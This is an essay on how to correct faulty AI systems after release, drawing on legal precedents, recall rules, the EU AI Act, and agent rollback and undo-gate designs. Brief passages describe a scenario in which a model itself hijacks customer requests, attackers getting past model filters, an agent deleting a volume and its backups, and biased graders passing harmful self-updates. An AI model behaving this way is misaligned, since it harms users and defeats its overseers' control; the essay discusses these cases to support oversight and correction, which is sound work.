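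The factors resemble the two sides of the formula, and they suit an AI model that many people rely on. Customers who have to leave a model and then return to it, as Fable 5's did, suffer this kind of interim change. But a developer may not know how far a model's fault extends, whereas a court reviewing a rule usually knows what the defect is.

Leaving a faulty rule in force also gives the agency less reason to fix it. Daugirdas notes in the *New York University Law Review* that by the time a court sends a rule back, the agency may have closed its file and moved its staff to other work. A developer that has already started on its next model could neglect a repair for the same reason, so permission to keep a faulty model running should come with a deadline for repairing it.

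A dispute over the Dakota Access oil pipeline raised the question of what counts as a serious defect. In 2017 a judge found errors in the environmental review behind the pipeline's easement, its permission to cross federal land, but thought the agency could probably fix them. The appeals court later upheld a decision to vacate the easement but reversed an order to stop the oil. According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vacatur and Remand of Dakota Access Pipeline Easement*, the court asked whether the agency could justify the procedure it had followed, rather than its final decision.

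If an AI developer skips a required safety test, a regulator could ask whether the developer had a good reason. Asking only whether the model would probably have passed gives developers little incentive to run tests before release.

### German protection for people who relied on a mistake

Section 48 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority withdraw an unlawful decision, but limits this power if the decision benefited someone. Suppose an authority wrongly grants a homeowner €10,000 towards a new heating system. It can't take the money back if she relied on the decision and her reliance outweighs the public interest in correcting it. Her reliance usually deserves protection if she has spent the money or made arrangements she can't reasonably undo.

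The recipient loses that protection if she obtained the grant by fraud or gave information that was wrong in an important respect. She also loses it if she knew the decision was unlawful, or failed to realize it through gross negligence. If the decision gave her something other than money, such as a permit, the authority can withdraw it but may have to compensate her for losses she suffered by relying on it. Except in cases of fraud, threats or bribery, the authority must act within a year of learning the facts that justify the withdrawal. The Social Code has a similar rule for welfare benefits.

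The rule applies easily to AI systems that make decisions about individuals, because the homeowner's position is the same whether an official or a program made the mistake. The Dutch government reached a similar result when it let parents keep most of the compensation it had paid them in error. The rule is harder to apply to withdrawing a whole model, because the developer usually hasn't promised any particular user that the model will stay available. Even then, the developer could follow the rule for permits by withdrawing the model and covering some of users' costs of switching.

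A mistake that benefits one person can harm another. If a program wrongly gives an applicant the last place on a course, letting him keep it because he has relied on it keeps out the person who should have had it. In many such cases, German law removes the special protection for reliance if the other person has challenged the decision and withdrawing it would resolve the complaint.

### Health hazard evaluations for medical devices

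A US medical device recall begins with a health hazard evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration considers whether the defect has already injured anyone, how likely and how serious an injury would be, and which groups face the greatest risk. It then puts the recall in one of three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and Class III covers those unlikely to harm anyone's health. Whoever plans the recall also has to consider whether essential products will remain available.

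Recalling a medical device does not always require removing it from patients. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a type of wire for implanted heart defibrillators because some had fractured. Doctors generally left working wires in place and monitored them, because removing one could kill the patient.

The heart wire evaluation's attention to vulnerable groups would be valuable for chatbots. For example, GPT-4o's average scores for detecting a crisis hid its poor performance early in a conversation about a minor's self-harm. But evaluators can list most of the ways a heart wire could fail because it has one purpose. A general chatbot has so many uses that they will miss some of the ways it could fail.

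The evaluation also mostly covers the danger from the product. An AI developer should evaluate the danger from the correction just as carefully, including who would lose access to the system and what they would use instead.

### Cancelling trades on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have to decide within minutes whether to undo a mistaken trade, because the buyer may soon resell the shares. US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" only if its price differs by at least a set percentage from a reference price, usually the last sale price. In normal trading hours, the minimum is 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. A trader generally has 30 minutes to ask for a review.

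If a share last sold for $20, a mistaken purchase at $21.50 stands, but the exchange can cancel one at $23 if the buyer complains in time. Since 2022 the exchanges have used percentage limits like this mainly where the automatic price bands that block extreme trades don't apply. They use wider limits for events that affect many stocks at once. After Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30%, and Knight bore most of its losses.

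A similar rule could work for AI agents that buy things. A shop and its customers could agree that either side may cancel an agent's order within 30 minutes if the price differs from the usual one by more than 50%. Neither side would have to prove how the agent reached its decision, and both would know when a sale was final. But the rule needs a reliable reference price and a mistake that shows up quickly, so it wouldn't help with bad medical advice or a wrongly refused loan.

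### Quoine v B2C2: a platform that reversed its customers' trades

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange but had no valid rule that allowed it to cancel absurd trades. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with a customer by reversing some of these trades.

Quoine ran the exchange and also placed most of its standing offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers, so the program stopped placing new ones in the market for ether priced in bitcoin. By 19 April few offers remained. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether for them at the best price available.

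The best offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software needed other traders' offers to calculate a price, and when it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, while the going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

Quoine's user agreement said that a completed order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website, which said it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine could not change the contract by posting a web page without alerting its users. Even if the statement had been part of the contract, it would not have covered these trades, because both sides' software had worked as intended. Quoine's broader reading would have let it cancel any trade it considered unreasonable.

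Quoine also argued that the trades were void because its two customers had made a mistake. The majority replied that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. It also considered whether, between writing the software and the trades, B2C2's programmer had known or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had meant to exploit that. The judges accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm.

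One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether anybody who learned of the circumstances would immediately have recognized a fundamental error. B2C2's programmer had e-mailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let a court undo the trades while protecting innocent third parties. Third parties could easily have been affected, because B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin through nine other exchanges before the reversal.

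Quoine's reversal was therefore also an error, but the courts did not fully undo it. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial that handing over the original amount would have caused Quoine substantial hardship, so the trial judge refused to order it and left B2C2 to claim damages.

B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input, and the majority based its test on that fact. The case did not involve modern AI, and the trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have "a mind of their own".

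The majority's test would work badly for an AI agent built on a language model. The people who trained the model never chose a price, so they would hardly ever have the knowledge the test requires, and almost every absurd purchase would stand. Mance's test is more suitable because it depends on the deal itself, but it works only for blatant errors, such as a price 250 times the going rate. An agent that pays 30% too much might have had a good reason. Fixed limits that both sides accept in advance, like those on stock exchanges, would settle more cases without a trial.

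### Australia's decision to validate old welfare debts

In December 2025 Australia retroactively legalized an unlawful method of calculating welfare debts instead of recalculating them. The method, called income apportionment, was simple arithmetic, not AI. Officials had used it since at least the early 1990s for people who worked while receiving benefits. The law generally required officials to count wages in the benefit fortnight in which the person earned them. But when a payslip covered parts of two fortnights and didn't show the days worked, officials spread the wages evenly across the pay period.

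Suppose a payslip shows $1,400 for 14 days, with 4 days in one benefit fortnight and 10 in the next. Officials would count $400 in the first fortnight and $1,000 in the second, even if the person did all the work in the first four days. In an example from the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), this method cuts a casual worker's benefit over four weeks from $526.50 to $463.80, creating a debt of $62.70. For other people, it produced a smaller debt than the correct method.

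The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that the error may have affected 5.5 million debts, owed by about 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid 97% of them. Officials found that 63% of a sample of 970 debts had involved income apportionment. They had enough information to recalculate 409 debts. Of these, 66% fell, 31% rose and 3% stayed the same, and the median change was less than $100.

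Recalculating a debt takes between 7.5 and 30 hours. At 7.5 hours each, redoing 63% of the 5.5 million debts would take about 26 million hours, or roughly 15,000 years of full-time work. The department values business employees' time at about $85 an hour, so even a simple recalculation would cost about $640, more than six times the typical change.

The department compared six options. Senior officials scored each one from −3 to +3 on fairness and on timeliness for six groups, including people with debts, employers and the general public. They averaged the two scores for each group and added up the averages.

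| Option | Total score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | −3 | About 160,000 paused cases remain unresolved |
| Waive and refund all the debts | −1 | The state returns about $4 billion, much of it validly owed |
| Recalculate every affected debt | −8 | It takes thousands of staff many years, and some debts rise |
| Validate the old method | +1 | Some people remain overcharged |
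| Validate it and waive up to $200 of each paused debt | +1 | People who have already repaid get nothing |
| Validate it and offer compensation | +2 | People have to apply |

Adding up the groups' scores gives employers' paperwork as much weight as the losses of people who paid too much, but recalculation would still come last if employers were left out. The ranking of compensation above a full waiver is less secure. Officials rated compensation as timely, although processing the applications could take until June 2029, and rated the waiver as slow. If both had received the same timeliness score, the waiver would have ranked higher. The $4 billion cost affected the scores only indirectly, through judgements about fairness.

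The department said it couldn't do a full cost-benefit analysis without knowing which debts the error had affected. The government's reviewers rated the analysis "adequate" but wanted more figures on costs and benefits, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025).

The Australian government chose to validate past decisions and offer compensation. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) provides that a past decision is not invalid "merely because" officials used the method. The Act preserves certain existing rights to sue and excludes Robodebt, a scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged tax records. The Parliamentary Library noted that some debts from the Robodebt programmes were based on payslips instead, and found it unclear how the exclusion applied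 to them.

Compensation depends on the size of the debt, according to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. People with an eligible debt of less than $200 get the full amount back, and the payment for larger debts is $200, $400 or $600. People can apply until 29 January 2027, or up to a year later in special circumstances, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up further claims over the use of income apportionment for that debt.

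Suppose officials had set two debts 25% too high. Someone charged $1,000 instead of $800 gets $200, which covers the whole overcharge, but someone charged $8,000 instead of $6,400 gets $600, which covers less than half. Someone whose debt was set too low also gets a payment. The flat amounts save the cost of recalculation, but the people with the largest overcharges bear some of the loss. The department expected only about 900,000 people to apply, and debts from before 20 September 2003 don't qualify.

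Critics objected to the government changing the law to excuse its own mistake. The Australian Greens' *Additional Comments* quote the legal expert Christopher Rudge, who said that validating past unlawful action should be "an absolute exception" if the law permits it at all. They also quote Economic Justice Australia, a group of welfare rights centres, which thought waiving all the debts would be much fairer. But more than 90% of people in the sample would still have owed something after a recalculation, so a waiver would mostly have returned money they did owe. Validation with compensation is a reasonable response to an old debt that was wrong by less than $100.

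Leaving the error in place is a poor answer for people with criminal convictions. The Parliamentary Library reports that the government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between May 2018 and May 2023 the method had affected. In November 2023, two people were serving prison sentences in such cases. The amount of a debt can affect the sentence, even if, as Services Australia argues, a wrong amount doesn't change a person's intention to commit fraud. These people can appeal and ask for a recalculation, but they have to start the process themselves. Even at 30 hours each, recalculating one debt for each of the 159 people would take one official less than three years, so the work of redoing millions of small debts is no reason to leave these uncorrected.

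An authority that uses AI could make this kind of correction much easier by keeping the information behind every decision and the exact version of the model. It could then rerun millions of cases with a corrected model instead of searching for old payslips, which would remove Australia's main reason for not recalculating. The authority would still have to decide what to do about people whose debts went up. It could follow the German approach, refunding those who had paid too much and generally leaving the others alone unless they had given false information.

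## Who may order a correction, and by what procedure

After deciding that an error is worth correcting, people must still decide who should correct it. Several parties may be able to do so, and they differ in what they know and how quickly they can act.

| Who acts | What they know | How fast they can move | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The design and the logs, but often little about how customers use the system | Minutes for a filter or shutdown, months for retraining | Owners, customers and regulators |
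| The business using the system | What happens to its own customers, but rarely the cause | Minutes to stop using it | Its customers, and sometimes a regulator |
| A regulator | What companies report, and what its own tests find | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | The government and the courts |
| A court | What the two sides present | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final ruling | Higher courts |
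| An AI agent | Its instructions and its record of the task, which may be incomplete | Seconds | Nobody directly, so the person or company running it has to answer for it |

Broadly, the faster a party can act, the fewer people check its decision first. An agent can cancel an order before anyone reads the complaint, while a court normally hears both sides. A fast decision can also be badly informed. The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took effect at once, but it depended on sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do.

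A business that uses an AI system usually can't repair the system but can stop using it, which affects only that business's customers. If a hospital's triage program fails because of how that hospital enters its data, the hospital should act first, because a change by the developer would also affect hospitals where the program works.

### Measures short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a plan for developers who discover a danger after releasing a model. The plan is meant for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of its measures would also suit smaller faults.

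| Measure | Example | Who loses something |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block one account, or keep access only for approved customers | Whoever the developer shuts out |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Heavy users |
| Restrict abilities | Filter answers, or stop an agent from setting itself new tasks | Users who need those abilities |
| Restrict purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses, or stop the model from browsing the web | Businesses that built those uses |
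| Shut the model down | Take it off the market, cut the power or destroy it | Everyone who uses it |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use a model's agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company brings back an old limit on prompts per hour, but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. A narrow measure like this is better only if it also stops the danger. In another scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but removes it completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

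The plan has four stages. During preparation, the developer decides what would trigger a correction, who may order it and what customers would use instead of the model. After release, it monitors the model. If something goes wrong, it contains the problem, looks for the cause and moves critical customers to their substitutes. In the last stage, it repairs and tests the model, decides whether to bring it back, and works out why its earlier checks missed the danger. The plan requires the developer to control access to the model, so it can't help once anyone can download it.

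O'Brien and colleagues expected corrections to become harder as more people came to depend on AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. Shutting down a widely used model could break customers' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The paper recommends that developers and customers agree in advance on substitutes, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. It also suggests refunds and a shared fund, like those shipowners use for large losses, to cover part of what a company loses by withdrawing a model.

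Its sequence for notifying customers is less convincing. Safety-critical customers, such as the makers of mental health apps, are notified first, while an e-mail and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. That makes sense when a power company relies on the model. But GPT-4o's most attached users were individual subscribers, and a developer following this sequence would have told them last.

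The paper doesn't settle who should have the authority to shut a model down, but one scenario shows why the night shift may need it. At 1 a.m., a model starts giving many customers answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded that someone is hijacking customers' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the company's written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team later discovers that the model itself was hijacking the requests. Knight Capital's staff had no such plan, and kept a faulty system connected while they looked for the cause.

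Toyota let any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord. That works because restarting a line is easy. The same reasoning suggests giving many people the power to pause an AI system, but very few the power to delete one.

### What developers have adopted

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the policies of 12 developers. All 12 include safeguards for released models, nine set conditions for stopping a planned release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. The conditions mostly concern a model that turns out to have a dangerous ability before the company has safeguards ready for it.

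METR lists nine elements that the policies tend to share. None is a plan for people who depend on a model that its developer has to remove, though individual policies may address this. Developers seem to have adopted the parts of the 2023 plan about spotting danger more readily than the parts about providing substitutes and giving notice.

The voluntary policies now have some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53, in a passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In 2026, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That scale could also give companies a common trigger for corrections. OpenAI's longer notice periods help users only when OpenAI chooses the date on which it retires a model.

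### What the EU AI Act means by withdrawal and recall

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives regulators powers that don't depend on a developer's promises. *Article 3*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "withdrawal" as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that organizations already have.

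Suppose 300 employers use a program that ranks job applicants. A withdrawal stops new employers from buying it and disrupts hardly anyone. A recall switches it off for the 300, perhaps in the middle of hiring. The removal of Fable 5 cut off existing customers, so it was closer to a recall in the Act's language, though most people would call it a withdrawal.

### The duty to correct and the duty to preserve evidence

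The Act puts the main duty to correct on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. This duty applies to high-risk systems, which include programs that screen job applicants and AI safety components in products such as lifts. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform the distributors and, where relevant, the businesses using the system.

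The provider doesn't need proof before it acts. That protects people from a company that keeps investigating as long as the product makes money. But the article doesn't mention the harm disabling a system can do, and only the words "as appropriate" leave room to consider it.

A quick repair can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to inform the authorities of a serious incident before their investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

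As worded, the rule requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission, and the first report can be incomplete. The rule therefore need not delay an urgent repair by more than a few minutes. AI developers also have an advantage over carmakers, because they can store an exact copy of the model, its instructions and its logs before changing the version in use.

### Which duties are in force

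The EU has postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting serious incidents and preserving evidence (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
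| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Correcting high-risk systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring (Article 20) | 2 December 2027 |
| Correcting high-risk systems built into regulated products (Article 20) | 2 August 2028 |

The second row currently has less effect than it appears to. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. Read literally, the duty to report applies to few or no systems before December 2027. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice an authority can use those powers only once its government has set it up, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out.

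The ban on sexual images, which did not apply until 2 December 2026, also contains a duty to correct. The ban covers systems intended for making such images, and general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation requires those safeguards to include correcting misuse that the provider observes or others report.

The regulation could also discourage thorough repairs. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect generally stays exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. A provider that finds a deep fault in an old system has a reason to make only a minor patch, because a redesign would subject the system to all the new duties. The EU could remove this incentive by letting providers make safety repairs without immediately losing the exemption.

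### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

The Commission can ask for measures against a risk to the EU as a whole only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not require this for withdrawal or recall, although these can disrupt far more people. Like any other request, they need only be necessary and appropriate.

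Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. This approach should usually harm users least, since they keep the model while the developer repairs it.

The AI Office also supervises most chatbots that run on their developer's own model. A national authority worried about one of these chatbots has to ask the office to act. Under the 2026 regulation, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if the chatbot is endangering people.

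Article 94 gives developers facing these measures the same procedural rights as makers of other regulated products, according to SpringLex, an online edition of EU law. They can expect to be given reasons and, unless the case is urgent, at least ten working days to respond. The article gives no similar right to people who use the model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets businesses that build on a model complain that its developer has broken the rules, but gives them no way to object that a correction would ruin their own product.

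### Approving an agent's recovery plan before it acts

An agent can finish a bad repair before a regulator can respond, so the plan needs to be checked before the agent carries it out. Kang and colleagues built a gate that checks every proposed action that would change something. A person first writes a catalogue of the agent's tools, recording what reverses each one and how much is lost in the reversal. The gate uses this catalogue to score each step needed to undo the proposed action, from 0 to 1. The whole undo plan gets the score of its weakest step.

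Suppose an agent wants to book a flight and charge a card. Cancelling the booking scores 0.95. The catalogue also lists 0.95 confidence for the refund, but the airline keeps 30% of the fare, so the refund scores 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The whole plan also scores 0.665, which is below the researchers' limit of 0.80, so the gate refuses it. Another version of the gate asks the user to confirm instead, but the researchers have verified results only for the version that refuses.

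A person can spot a mistake in the plan more easily than in a bare "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. But the plan is only a prediction, because the gate doesn't simulate the state after the action. If the catalogue's author had assumed that PocketOS could restore a deleted volume from its backups, the gate might have approved the deletion that destroyed both the volume and the backups. For a repair after an accident, the agent should therefore also list what has already taken effect, and someone else should check that list.

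### A recovery package for agents that change themselves

Some agents now rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that a rollback of such a change should be a tested procedure, not an informal instruction to put the old prompt back. The team would prepare a package with

- the earlier configuration, including the versions of the tools the agent used
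- information on whether the earlier version can read the agent's current memory
- the migration steps needed to restore service, such as converting data back to the old format

It would also identify, before switching the new version on, which of its actions nobody can reverse, and put stricter controls on those.

A team restoring an earlier version of an AI system can easily overlook the system's memory. Suppose a support agent changes its customer notes from a single text into separate fields for complaints, refunds and promises. A week later the company restores the old version, which can't read the new notes. The agent then has no record of the refunds it promised that week, unless the team has a way to convert the notes back and has tested it on a copy.

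Nobody has yet tested Lonkar's proposal on a real agent. His one experiment simulates the rule for accepting updates, not the recovery package. The package still looks worth adopting, since each part addresses a known way a rollback can fail.

### A procedure in ten steps

Suppose 2,000 pharmacies use an AI assistant to check doses, and a pharmacist reports that it recommended ten times the right dose for a child. The company that developed the assistant could proceed in this order.

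1. Contain the fault. The company blocks answers about children's doses and asks pharmacists to check them by hand. It leaves the rest of the assistant running.
2. Preserve the evidence. It copies the model, its instructions, its logs and the documents it searches before anyone edits them, and informs any authority it has to inform.
3. Confirm the error. A pharmacist from outside the company puts the same question to the copy, along with a few hundred similar ones. The team also tries the previous version, which may have the same fault.
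4. List who relies on the system. The list includes patients, who never chose it, and small pharmacies where nobody else is on duty at night to check a dose.
5. Choose the narrowest correction that removes the error. If the dose came from a misprinted table in the documents, the company replaces the table. If it came from the model's weights, the company may need a lasting filter or a new model.
6. Test the correction. The tests cover adults' doses and other drugs as well as the question that went wrong.
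7. Give notice. The company tells pharmacies what will change and when, and which earlier answers they should check again.
8. Carry it out in stages. Twenty pharmacies get the correction first, then 200, then the rest. A named person can stop the process, and the company has written down in advance what would make her do so.
9. Watch for new harm. The company looks for mistakes of other kinds, and asks pharmacists directly, because many will not report a small problem.
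10. Keep a way back. The old version still has the fault, so going back means restoring it with the block on children's doses in place.

Containment comes before preserving evidence because another child could get the wrong dose while the company is making copies. Since the evidence hasn't been copied yet, containment should leave the system intact, and a block does that better than a hurried rollback. In this case, notice comes after testing because the company can't describe a correction it hasn't settled on. People who will permanently lose a model need notice much earlier. The company also has to prepare a way to reverse the correction before the eighth step, although it may never use it.

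The sixth step can mislead the company if whatever grades the answers is biased towards the new version. In one setting of Lonkar's simulation, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader's bias added 0.25, so they seemed to gain 0.15, above the 0.05 needed to pass. A rule that used the grader's scores without checking for bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten. A rule that first measured the bias accepted no harmful updates, but it needed a lot of data to accept the good ones. It accepted only 66% of them with two samples of 5,000 cases for each measure, and all of them with two samples of 20,000.

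For abilities that a company wants to protect, Lonkar also recommends comparing each repaired version with a fixed earlier version as well as the latest one. If each repair may lower the assistant's score by two points from the previous version, ten repairs can lower it by 20 points without any of them failing the test.

### Emergency powers that expire

A ten-step procedure takes too long in an emergency. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, and Cruise's car began dragging a pedestrian within two seconds of hitting her. O'Brien and colleagues would let software impose some restrictions automatically, such as blocking instructions for making a pathogen, because nobody can take the instructions back once a user has them. A company that waited for an outside expert in such a case would be putting other people at risk to follow a procedure.

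An emergency justifies skipping only the steps there is no time for. The company or regulator can contain the danger at once and complete the remaining steps afterwards. But it may never complete them, and a restriction imposed on suspicion may become permanent because nobody has to decide anything further. An expiry date prevents this by ending the restriction on a set day unless someone renews it and gives reasons.

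A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no time limit to force the government to defend it.

Expiry also reduces the harm from acting on weak evidence. Suppose a company's monitoring raises 20 alarms a year and only one is real. If each alarm pauses a feature for four hours unless someone extends the pause, the false alarms keep features offline for 76 hours a year. If a committee has to lift each pause and takes two weeks to do so, the total is 266 days. Staff who expect a two-week pause will hesitate to raise the alarm, even when the problem is real.

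If a restriction has an expiry date, a harmful system could come back into use because an official missed the deadline, or renewal could become a formality. Where lives are at stake, the restriction should therefore be extended briefly while someone who didn't impose it, such as a judge or an independent panel, decides whether to renew it. Each renewal should require better evidence than the last, since investigators have had more time to find it. Emergency powers should not cover deleting a model or its records, because the deletion couldn't be reversed when the order expired.
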